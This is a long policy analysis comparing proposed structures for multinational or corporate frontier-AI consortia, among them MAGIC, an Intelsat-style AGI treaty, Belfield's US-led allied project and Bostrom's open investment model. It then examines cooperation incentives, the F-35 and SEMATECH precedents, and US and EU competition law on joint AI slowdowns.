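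Europe has so far built less than this. The EU's "AI factories", which support start-ups and academic researchers, can each spend at most €400 million on compute, enough for about 5,000 top chips. In early 2025, OpenAI was building clusters of more than 100,000. The Centre for Future Generations hopes that a newer EU scheme, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, could grow into the research hub of a CERN for AI. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what Europe needs.

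Security may be a deeper problem with the CERN comparison than money. CERN can admit scientists from rival countries because its discoveries have no significant military use. Belfield argues that frontier AI is a strategic asset, which makes cooperation between adversaries much harder and theft much more damaging. Bostrom asks how a laboratory with staff from around the world, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, could keep its code from spies. The Centre for Future Generations proposes running programmes with different levels of security side by side and protecting sensitive technology through tiers of membership. That might work, but the laboratory would resemble CERN less as it classified more of its research.

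*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposes a laboratory for "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and resources but too little of either to reach the frontier alone. Members would contribute money, compute, data or staff, and receive licensing rights in proportion to their contributions. Appointed managers, overseen by member states, would run a few core sites with considerable freedom. The founders would decide who owns what and whether to license or release the models, but every member would be guaranteed access.

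These countries start far behind in computing power. By the blueprint's count, the G7 countries other than the United States had compute equivalent to 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, but American companies are building too. Abecassis and colleagues think the partnership could still get close to the frontier by choosing promising methods that depend less on scale. They also hope to bring researchers home, since 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure is less encouraging than it looks, because it would include, for example, a Canadian who has worked in California for twenty years.

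Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries should not rely only on models that anyone can download, because licences can restrict their use (Meta's Llama licence prohibits most military applications) and governments will probably stop companies from releasing models once these become dangerous enough. The prediction about governments had not obviously come true by July 2026, when downloadable Chinese models still accounted for most of the activity on OpenRouter. If it does come true, countries that waited will find it expensive to start developing their own models.

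A harder problem for the blueprint is that it assumes members can keep buying advanced chips, most of which American companies sell. A partnership meant to end dependence on American models would still depend on American chips, unless its members also built a chip industry. If the supply stopped, it would at least keep the models it had already trained. A new frontier developer would benefit the rest of the world by making it harder for the United States or China to dominate AI, but it would also add a competitor to the race.

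### A partnership led by the United States

Belfield wants many of the same countries to join the United States instead. His candidates include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and France. Allied governments, technology companies and large investors would share the cost and jointly acquire the chips. He considers the Joint Strike Fighter programme, in which allies help pay for an American-led aircraft, a closer analogy than CERN.

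The partnership would grow in five phases:

1. The governments agree on a pilot project and promise to buy the next generation of AI chips before anyone has made them.
2. The partnership builds a data centre with those chips and trains a frontier model, with thorough safety tests and protection against foreign spies.
3. If the pilot works, it repeats the process with each new generation of chips, roughly every one to two years.
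4. It absorbs the remaining private and national projects. Governments would not ban these, but chipmakers would sell the best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership.
5. It makes agreements with adversaries and lets them verify some of its activities, though they cannot join.

Users in the partner countries could reach the model through a central service, or the partnership could transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access. In the first three phases, the partnership would be a serious competitor to outside developers, who could compete with it to some extent. In the fourth phase, the partnership would become a centralised project.

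Belfield compares this partnership with a private project and a purely national one on seven properties. In his ranking, 1 is best.

| Property | Allied project | National project | Private project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Secure | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Safe | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Non-adversarial (avoids harmful racing) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Peaceful (avoids instability and war) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Not prone to misuse | 1 | 3 | 2 |
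| Feasible | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Belfield ranks the allied project first on five properties, second on security and last on feasibility. He presents these judgements as a contribution to an unsettled debate. The ranks also don't show how large the differences are. If the allied project is only slightly safer than the others but almost impossible to set up, ranking first on five properties is a weak reason to choose it.

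Belfield claims that the allied project is the least prone to misuse, partly because it would have several decision-makers. But he also expects the US government to make the final decisions after notifying or consulting its allies, and wants the data centres to be on American soil under American security. Allies could complain or withdraw. Withdrawal is a serious threat while the project needs their money for the next data centre, and the project's phases give them a new chance to leave every year or two. The threat becomes much weaker once the United States has a model powerful enough to let it manage without them. By then the partnership may also have absorbed the private competitors, which Belfield admits would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". An allied project still looks harder to misuse than a secret national one, because several countries would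 debate such a large programme in public, but it is much less clear that it would be better than having several competing companies.

The project's first-place ranking for peacefulness is also doubtful. Belfield argues that a US president could not easily plan a surprise attack if allies and companies had to agree to it, and that the project could show adversaries its risk assessments. Yet it would exclude China and prolong the restrictions on its chip supply, and Belfield accepts that adversaries could feel threatened. He also counts a clear lead over China among the project's main advantages. China might see an alliance that controls nearly all the world's advanced chips as more dangerous than the United States alone. Inspections could reassure China, but the ranking would be more convincing if they came in the first phase instead of the last, after the lead has grown.

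Belfield argues that the United States should share the project with its allies because they have things it needs, including Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and cheap electricity in Canada and France. If the United States shut them out, they could use these in a project of their own. He doubts that they would get far, since the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence. The allies' weak bargaining position helps to explain why his design gives them so little formal power.

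### Intelsat from 1964 to 2001

Intelsat, a satellite business, gave its members votes. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) because they think that AGI will be mainly a commercial technology and that Intelsat is therefore a better precedent than a weapons programme or a physics laboratory.

In 1961 the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. It could have built a worldwide system alone, but it committed to an international one before consulting any other country. President Kennedy's government wanted a quick success that would win friends in poorer countries, and a system imposed by one superpower would have undermined that goal. Some cooperation was unavoidable anyway, because each country had to build a ground station or let Americans build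 one.

The government also wanted to prevent a private monopoly. AT&T handled almost all international calls from the United States and planned a network of medium-altitude satellites. These would move across the sky and need expensive ground stations. AT&T also had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. The government preferred satellites that stay above the same point on the Earth, which work with simpler equipment. An international project let the government choose both the technology and the owner.

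Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to work with other countries on a communications satellite system. Telecommunications carriers held half its shares and the general public the other half, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors. In August 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that founded Intelsat. Intelsat owned the satellites, COMSAT managed the system, and other companies competed for contracts to build it.

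Members invested capital, paid for their use of the satellites and received a return on their investment. Votes depended on expected use, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. Bostrom points out that influence was roughly in line with contributions. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, partly because the formula counted long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii. New members would reduce this share, but never below 50.5%, though important decisions also needed some allied votes. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they realised that they lacked the technology and settled for a promise to renegotiate.

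The United States kept that promise. Negotiations began in 1969, the year Intelsat's satellites first covered every continent, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much Americans used the system, and gave members a procedure for setting up separate systems, which the interim agreements had not allowed. Intelsat itself took over management from COMSAT over the following years.

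Competition then weakened Intelsat. It faced domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. To keep customers in rich countries it had to lower its prices, and its rules against price discrimination meant poor countries paid the lower prices too. This helped poor countries, but rich members lost interest in supporting the organisation. The end of the Cold War also removed America's main political reason for taking part. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

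### From satellites to AGI

Intelsat shows that a dominant country can share a valuable technology, keep control at first and later give up its majority. But the Americans gave it up under favourable conditions. Everyone had expected the Europeans to catch up technically and bargain harder in the second negotiation, and the choice that mattered most to Washington, the type of satellite, had already been made. With AGI, the leading country's advantage might grow, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States would then have less reason to trade later influence for early control.

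Intelsat is an especially poor guide to how an AGI consortium should handle secrecy. Its members had free access to all its inventions and technical data. Armed forces could keep classified satellites in separate systems, but even then, US export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military programmes. Civilian and military uses of AGI would be harder to separate, because the same model could help a bank with its accounts and an army with its cyberattacks. Forethought suggests giving full technological access to a small group of founders, perhaps only the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence), and less to everyone else.

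AGI would also spread more easily than satellite technology. Intelsat's members needed a rocket to put a satellite into orbit, however much they knew about building one, and the US government controlled the rockets. But a country that obtained an AGI's weights would need only enough chips to run it. Open sharing of technical information, one of the main reasons for Europeans to join Intelsat, could therefore be the most dangerous thing an AGI consortium offered. Forethought leaves open how to share useful technology widely while holding back dangerous technology.

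MacAskill later turned the idea into a draft treaty. Forethought's 2026 version has nine founders: the Five Eyes, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip production. It leaves out Taiwan, the most important chipmaker, as a founder to make it easier for China to join later. Members would pay in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. The treaty reserves 10% for all countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained frontier models without permission or attacked members, and offers the remaining 23% for sale to other countries, companies and individuals.

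Only countries would vote. The United States could settle most questions alone, but major ones, such as when to release a model, would need wider agreement. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than those companies could otherwise manage. Members could not train models with more than 10^27 FLOP outside the project unless it approved and could verify that the model would be unable to automate AI research. This limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's but is also meant to prevent rivals. Non-member countries in good standing would get a share of the profits and cheap but restricted access to the models. Members would cut all other countries off from AI-related trade.

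The treaty copies Intelsat's two-stage approach, but its interim terms would last until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. This timing is risky because the United States might by then have become far stronger than all the other members together, whereas Intelsat's smaller members had grown stronger by the time they renegotiated. To address this, MacAskill proposes giving the other founders physical safeguards from the start, such as data centres on their own territory and the means to shut down those in America. He also argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than any one of them, since each member would demand protection from the rest.

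He tentatively considers this the best feasible option, but worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and the concentration of power compared with well-regulated private development. The treaty would spread power more widely than a project run by Washington alone, but would probably concentrate it more than regulated competition between companies. The second comparison is the relevant one for a country that already has several frontier companies.

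### A company open to investors everywhere

Bostrom's Open Global Investment model would keep AI development in companies. Private individuals, pension funds, foreign governments and other investors would fund it. Even America's rivals could buy shares, with any one country perhaps limited to 20%. A company's leaders would decide what to build and whom to sell it to, within limits set by the host country, most likely the United States. The host could block dangerous products, but would promise not to seize the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares.

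Several such companies might compete, much as they do now, or a government could favour one by restricting its competitors' access to chips or letting it buy those competitors. Bostrom does not choose between these versions, but the choice matters more than almost anything else in the model. Favouring one company would replace competition with a centralised project, even though the company would be publicly listed.

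Bostrom argues that open investment would be fairer to the world than an American state project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to almost 1, when one person has everything. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so if they all had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96 (1 − 0.042). He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, which is still extremely unequal.

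That comparison also fits profits better than control. In Bostrom's illustration, an ordinary Class A share carries one vote and a Class C share, which might go to founders, carries 1,000. If 1% of all shares are Class C and the rest are Class A, every 100 shares carry 1,000 Class C votes and 99 Class A votes, so the owners of the Class C shares have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer to distribute both profits and votes widely, but the share structure doesn't guarantee that.

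The stronger argument for the model is that investors already trust property law. In a later version of his paper, Bostrom notes that Congress can override a treaty with a new statute, which leaves foreign partners with no remedy in American courts. Less formal promises are even weaker. The United States agreed during the Second World War to continue full cooperation with Britain on atomic energy, then ended it by law in 1946. Foreign shareholders have better protection, because the US Constitution requires due process and just compensation when the government takes private property.

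Compensation would not restore a shareholder's influence, however. Another of Bostrom's examples is the Black Hills, which the United States seized from the Sioux in the 1870s in violation of a treaty. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that the Sioux were entitled to about $100 million. They have never accepted the money, which has grown to around $2 billion, because they want the land. A country that had lost its say over the first superintelligence might not be satisfied with money either.

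One reader of the paper, who had declined an early chance to invest in Anthropic, objected that the model would legitimise an enormous windfall for founders and early investors who had made the world more dangerous. Someone replied in the same discussion that society should not retroactively confiscate the gains of people who had followed the rules, but could tax extremely large incomes at higher rates. This deals with part of the objection, since taxes would shrink the founders' fortunes but leave them their votes.

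Bostrom concedes that other countries might prefer a joint project of governments, modeled on Intelsat, because it could seem a more legitimate way to introduce AGI than a foreign corporation. It could also spare those countries American taxes on their share of the profits.

### The forms side by side

| Form | Who pays | Who owns it | Who decides | Who may train frontier models | Who gets access |
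|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Member states | Member states, under a treaty | Member states, with no voting rule proposed | Only MAGIC | Members get approved results; vetted scientists see the research |
| European CERN for AI | The EU, member countries and companies | A public body under EU law | Member countries, advised by expert boards | Anyone | Research partners and licence holders |
| Middle-power partnership | Members, in money, compute, data or staff | Founders would settle this | Appointed managers, under the oversight of members | Anyone | Members, with rights that reflect their contributions |
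| US-led allied partnership | Allied governments, companies and investors | The partners jointly | The US government, after consulting the others | Anyone at first; later mostly or only the partnership | The United States first, then users in partner countries |
| Intelsat-style AGI treaty | Members, in proportion to their shares | The United States 52%, others 48% | Member countries, with a US majority on most questions | Only the project above 10^27 FLOP, with approved exceptions | Members; restricted access for others in good standing |
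| Open Global Investment | Investors worldwide | Shareholders | Company leaders, within the host government's rules | Several companies, or one favoured company | Customers, unless the host restricts sales |

Founders can also combine these forms over time. Bostrom suggests starting with an ordinary company and adding a treaty if governments later agree on one. Speed is a good reason to do this. Intelsat's interim agreements came two years after the American law that began the process, and the definitive ones came more than ten years after it. A government that expects AGI within a few years may have time only for a company, a contract or a provisional agreement with a few close allies. Countries that join later will then have to bargain over rules the first members wrote for themselves.

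## Getting rival companies and governments to contribute and stay

Once a consortium's legal form is settled, its members still have to supply the chips, staff and methods. Each company has to agree to join, hand over people and ideas it would rather keep, trust its rivals with its trade secrets, and accept a division of the gains. If it later pulls ahead, it has to stay even though it no longer needs the others much. Governments that join an international project face most of the same choices.

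### Free riding

Safety research is a natural first thing to pool, because one company can use a method for controlling AI without leaving less of it for the others. The same property may tempt companies and states to spend too little and hope to use what others produce, which economists call free riding. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a company bears the whole cost of its safety work but captures only part of the benefit.

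Suppose four companies could each contribute one unit of safety research, which costs the contributor 1 and is worth 0.4 to each of the four, including the contributor. Contributing leaves a company 0.6 worse off than withholding, whatever the others do, because it pays 1 and gets back 0.4 from its own unit. Each company therefore withholds, and all of them end up with 0. If all four had contributed, each would have received 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 at a cost of 1, a gain of 0.6.

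Now suppose the government adds two units for every unit a company contributes. Each contribution then puts three units into the pool, which are worth 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 units to that company. This is more than the one unit it contributed, so the company gains by contributing even if nobody else does.

| Other companies that contribute | Withhold, no match | Contribute, no match | Withhold, with match | Contribute, with match |
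|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

The match works only because the government pays it when a company contributes. If the government gave the pool eight units unconditionally, each company would gain 3.2 units but would still lose 0.6 by adding a unit of its own. In this example, the match must also be at least 1.5 public units per private unit, because a company recovers its contribution only if each unit it gives adds at least 2.5 units to the pool (2.5 × 0.4 = 1). The match is also expensive, since taxpayers pay for eight of the twelve units.

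A company with more at stake might contribute without any subsidy. If one of the four valued each unit at 1.2, perhaps because it would lose more customers after an accident, it would do the research alone and the other three would not need to contribute. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers may be in this position on AI safety, forming what the economist Mancur Olson called a "privileged group". Such a country can get a consortium started, but it will probably also pay for most of it.

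Founders can instead reserve the results for members, so that outsiders get nothing. The fourth company then gains 0.6 by joining the other three. But a consortium of two would give each member 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, so a company gains by joining only if at least two others join. Making pledges binding only once three companies have signed would solve this problem. Reserving the results is less attractive for safety research than for most things, however, because outsiders who lack a method for controlling AI also endanger the members.

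### Staff and trade secrets

A consortium can easily count the money and computing time a company contributes, but it has much more trouble telling whether an engineer the company sends is one of its best, or whether the training method the company shares is the one it uses.

The public match stops working if a company can pass off a worthless unit as a real one. The government still adds its two units, so the company gains 0.8 at no cost, compared with 0.2 from an honest contribution. If all four companies cheat, the pool holds only the government's eight units, and each company gets 3.2 instead of 3.8. Audits can keep companies honest only if the average penalty for cheating is at least 0.6. If auditors catch half the fakes, the fine must be at least 1.2, which is more than an honest contribution would have cost.

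Companies also have legitimate reasons not to lend their best people to a joint laboratory. The law firm Cravath (2026) noted in its June newsletter that two leading researchers, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, had left Google for OpenAI and Anthropic. Lending out such researchers introduces them to rivals that might hire them, and they take what they know with them when they move.

SEMATECH, an American chip-making consortium, faced the secrecy problem early. Fourteen companies that made roughly four-fifths of America's chips founded it in 1987, when Japanese competitors were overtaking them. Each paid 1% of its chip sales every year, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The Defense Department added about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget. Members lent around 220 of the 400 technical staff, for between six months and two and a half years.

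SEMATECH's members planned to develop better manufacturing processes together, but they competed on those processes, and several companies were reluctant to reveal theirs. SEMATECH turned instead to improving the machines that all its members bought from outside suppliers, which helped every member without revealing any company's methods. Three members, LSI Logic, Micron and Harris, had left by 1993.

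The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared SEMATECH's members with other American chipmakers in *High-tech R&D Subsidies* (1996). They reasoned that members' research spending would rise if the consortium committed them to work they would otherwise have left to others, and fall if it let them stop duplicating each other's work. They estimated that membership cut the companies' total research spending by about $300 million a year, more than SEMATECH's entire budget. This supports the idea that members were reducing duplication. It also weakens the case for the subsidy, because companies that save money by sharing research have a reason to share without one. The members did give up federal funding after 1996. However, the estimate assumes that non-members, many of them much smaller, are a fair comparison.

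An AI consortium could copy SEMATECH's change of direction by working on secure chips, defences for data centres or shared safety tests. It should then expect its members to spend less of their own money on this work. That is harmless if the cuts only remove needless duplication, but some duplication is useful in safety research because a second team may catch the first team's mistake.

A company can also let partners use a model while keeping its weights. Anthropic did this in Project Glasswing, which gave companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft a preview of its Mythos model for defensive security work, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*. But a partner could still distil the model, which means training a new model on its outputs. The same comments quote a White House memo accusing foreign entities,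 mainly in China, of distilling American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, which a partner with legitimate access would not need.

### Dividing the gains

If partners wait until the work is done to divide the gains, one can demand better terms from another that has already made an investment it cannot recover, a problem known as hold-up. Suppose a company spends 5 on adapting its software to a shared data centre and expects to gain 8. Once it has spent the money, whoever controls the timetable could demand 6 of the 8 in return for continued access. The company would accept, since 2 is better than nothing, but it would lose 3 overall. A company that expects this will not invest.

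Terms that change when AGI arrives are particularly risky. The software developer Willison (2026) records that, for years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to become void once AGI was achieved. The clause was intended to keep AGI from becoming one investor's commercial property. But it meant that Microsoft would lose its rights just when they became most valuable, and that OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI early. In October 2025 the two companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. The clause appeared to end in April 2026.

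A consortium could avoid some of this by tying payments to things an accountant can check, such as revenue, dates or computing hours. It could also ask each partner to invest in small stages, so that nobody has much to lose at once. Neither method helps much with the weights of a finished model, which are very valuable and which the partners cannot split.

### Leaving once ahead

Companies often keep their promises to one another because they expect to need each other again. Suppose the four companies without a public match can all see who contributes, and will stop cooperating for good if anyone withholds. A company that withholds gets 1.2 once and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps contributing gets 0.6 in every round. If the chance of another round is always p, continuing to contribute is worth 0.6 / (1 − p) in total. At p = 0.8 that is 3, well above the 1.2 from withholding. At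 p = 0.3 it is only about 0.86, so the company does better by withholding. The two choices are equal at p = 0.5, and contributing is better whenever p is higher.

A company that expects to reach AGI soon, and to need no partners afterwards, has little incentive to keep cooperating, like a player in a repeated game that will probably end soon. Its partners can work this out too, and may withdraw first.

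The leader also gets less out of each round. Suppose its unit is still worth 0.4 to everyone, but the other three companies' units are now worth only 0.1 each to the leader. It contributes 1 and receives 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so it loses 0.3 even when everybody contributes honestly. The other companies still gain 0.6 each. If each of them paid the leader 0.2, the leader would gain 0.3 and they would keep 0.4 each, so all four would benefit from the deal. In a real consortium, the leader might well ask for votes instead of money, and its partners would then be giving it more power in exchange for its loyalty.

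Founders could require each member to post a deposit that it forfeits if it leaves, and could let the remaining members keep using whatever it contributed. These terms are sensible for ordinary research, but if control of the first superintelligence is at stake, it isn't clear that any deposit a company could afford would be large enough to keep it from leaving.

### The Joint Strike Fighter

The Joint Strike Fighter program, Haydn Belfield's preferred precedent for an allied AI project, has kept most of its partners for more than twenty years. The United States and eight allies used it to develop the F-35 warplane, and the allies joined in three tiers based on how much they paid towards development.

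| Tier | Partners | Approximate contribution to development |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Britain | $2 billion |
| 2 | Italy and the Netherlands | $1 billion and $800 million |
| 3 | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey | $100–200 million each |

Partners in a higher tier had more influence over the design and more staff in the programme office. All the partners would receive aircraft ahead of other foreign buyers. Their companies could compete for contracts but, unlike in many European arms projects, they were not guaranteed a share of the work.

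The partthe countries paid for did not include full access to the technology. In 2006 Britain threatened not to buy the aircraft unless it could operate and upgrade them independently. It received assurances and stayed, but in 2009 an American official in the programme confirmed that no partner would get the software's source code. Allies in a joint AI project would probably have the same quarrel over model weights and would again have to decide whether American assurances were enough.

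The US Government Accountability Office reported that the estimated cost of developing and buying the F-35 rose from $233 billion in 2001 to $396 billion in 2012, although the planned number of aircraft fell from 2,866 to 2,457. The cost per aircraft roughly doubled, from $81 million to $161 million. In 2003 the office had warned that the partners did not have to share increases in development costs. The United States bore most of those increases, but all the participating countries faced higher prices for the aircraft.

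Few partners left the F-35 programme, partly because they had already spent money they could not get back and their companies held contracts to make parts. Canada argued for years about whether to buy any of the aircraft but kept paying its dues, partly so that its firms could bid for work. The United States expelled only one partner, Turkey, in 2019, for buying a Russian air-defence system. Turkey lost its aircraft and its future contracts, and the Pentagon expected to spend more than $500 million replacing Turkish suppliers, who made over 900 parts.

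Shared production can keep partners in a project because each can hurt the others by leaving. It works less well for AI, where a partner may contribute an idea that the others keep after that partner leaves. Partners in the F-35 fighter programme could have bought French, Swedish or other European jets instead. Members of a centralised AI project would have no such alternative, which would make them more likely to stay and easier to exploit.

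### What competition law lets rivals share

Even when companies want to cooperate, their lawyers may object. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as price-fixing, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without hearing any justification.

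Joint research normally falls under the rule of reason, and the National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees this for genuine research and production ventures. Congress passed the act for research in 1984 and extended it to production in 1993. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement, successful plaintiffs can recover only actual damages for the notified conduct, instead of the usual triple damages. SEMATECH used this protection. For production ventures, the limit on damages applies only if the main facilities are in the United States, so an allied project with its data centres in Canada might not qualify.

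The Act doesn't protect exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales that the venture doesn't reasonably need. It also generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict a member's research outside the venture, except as far as necessary to prevent the misuse of shared secrets. A joint safety laboratory would therefore fit the Act quite well, but a consortium whose members promised to stop training their own frontier models probably would not.

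An August 2026 article in Just Security argues that the Act is generally of little use to AI companies because their research moves too fast for formal contracts, and that official agency advice often takes months. This is a fair objection for two laboratories that want to share findings about a dangerous model this week, but it applies much less to a lasting consortium, which needs a formal agreement anyway. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the lawyer Evan Miller, similarly finds that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the argument over exemptions suggests.

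Companies nevertheless have less official guidance than before. The agencies' 2000 guidelines had a safe harbour for research collaborations that left at least three comparable, independent research efforts outside, so it could have covered a consortium with several strong competitors but not a centralised project. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, and by July 2026 they were working on new ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, has asked them to presume that genuine AI research ventures help competition.

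Uncertainty about antitrust law may already be limiting what companies share. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety in 2025, but only models that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics repeats a suggestion that antitrust concerns may limit such work on unreleased models. That is plausible, but companies have many other reasons to hide an unreleased model from a competitor.

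Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar ban, but allows agreements that promote technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and some competition remains. A regulation that runs until mid-2035 automatically exempts joint research by competitors if their combined market share is no more than 25%. The exemption requires that all partners have full access to the final results and stay free to do research in unrelated fields, and in the same field once the joint work ends. The access requirement is hard to reconcile with confining dangerous results to a few people. Several leading developers could also easily exceed the 25% limit. They would then have to judge for themselves whether their agreement was lawful, and could face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they were wrong.

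### Joint limits on training and release

The legal risk grows when competitors agree to slow down. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that an agreement among rivals to stop developing and releasing products looks like a restriction of output, which courts ordinarily treat as illegal per se.

He applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Each developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities, pauses work on any model that fails, and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. Work resumes when the danger has been investigated and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but so is the chance that they all will. A formal agreement is legally much riskier. An arrangement in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor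 is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Felstead points out that the commitments, notification, verification and penalties needed to make a pause work would also prove in court that the companies had an agreement.

Good intentions might not protect companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. It held that the Sherman Act does not allow the defense that competition itself is too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people who never bought the product, but few companies would want to go through years of litigation to find out. Some may have to, because in September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow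 AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

Competition law is more tolerant of deeper integration. The Supreme Court held in *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006) that a lawful joint venture may set the price of its own products without committing a per se offence. By the same reasoning, a consortium that owned a model could probably decide to release it later. Its members would risk breaking competition law if they also agreed to delay their separate models. They could avoid that risk by merging their frontier work completely, but a merger of all the leading developers would have to survive merger review and would leave the country with a centralised project. Competition law could therefore lead cautious companies to choose the structure that most concentrates power.

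Government involvement does not automatically make an agreement legal. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme gave the oil companies no immunity. Congress can grant immunity. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to protect themselves from competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for regulation and exemptions at once. Hanley and Rao (2026) likewise call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

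The suspicion is reasonable, since companies that may legally agree to slow down could also use the agreement to keep out newcomers. A narrower exemption would carry less of that risk. In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks drafted the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which deals with sharing information about the risks of frontier models. Gold reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) that senators had also secured a narrow exemption at one stage of the year's negotiations over the defence bill. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection at all.

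Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at set capability thresholds. Companies that obey such a law are not conspiring and don't need a consortium to coordinate them.

### Subsidies, chips, promises and compulsion

The Defense Production Act offers another way around the antitrust problem. Section 708 lets the president sponsor "voluntary agreements" between companies and gives those who follow an approved agreement a defence against antitrust claims. The president must first find a possible direct threat to national defence, and the attorney general must then find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. President Trump made the first of these findings on 11 June 2026, in a memorandum about weapons supply quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Section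 708 does not obviously rule out an agreement on AI security or testing, but a joint slowdown would be a strange use of a law meant to increase production.

Immunity makes it safer to join but doesn't give anyone a reason to do so. Governments have several ways to supply one.

| Method | What it obtains best | Main weakness | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | Contributions that officials can count | Small beside frontier budgets | Some defence production money exists, but Congress must approve large sums |
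| Access to chips | Participation by anyone who wants to train at the frontier | Can starve outside competitors | A proposal, though export controls already limit foreign buyers |
| OpenAI's promise to assist a rival | A voluntary exit from the race | OpenAI would judge whether the conditions were met | Missing from OpenAI's 2026 principles |
| Defense Production Act orders | Priority for government contracts, perhaps including compute | Cannot obtain willing staff or good ideas | Due to expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it |

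Subsidies suit companies that need money, but frontier companies need a great deal. Title III of the Defense Production Act allows loans, purchases and subsidies. In October 2026 the administration announced up to $150 million of this money for oil refineries, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the act's fund may carry over at most $750 million in uncommitted money each year, and some kinds of support above $50 million need an act of Congress. The full $750 million would cover less than 1% of the cost of a $100 billion data centre. A government could probably offer more by contributing what companies can't buy, such as intelligence about foreign spies or faster permits for power stations.

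Access to chips is a stronger incentive. Belfield proposes that only developers who submit to oversight should be able to accumulate enough advanced chips for frontier training, and that only countries with certified regulation should be able to import them. He notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of nuclear equipment under export control. The incentive would weaken if better algorithms reduced the need for chips, or if developers learned to train across many small sites. Restricting access also requires a government order, because chipmakers and AI companies that privately agreed to cut off a competitor would risk an antitrust case for an illegal boycott.

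A company can remain an independent competitor if it only has to accept inspections to get the chips, but not if it has to train its models inside the consortium.

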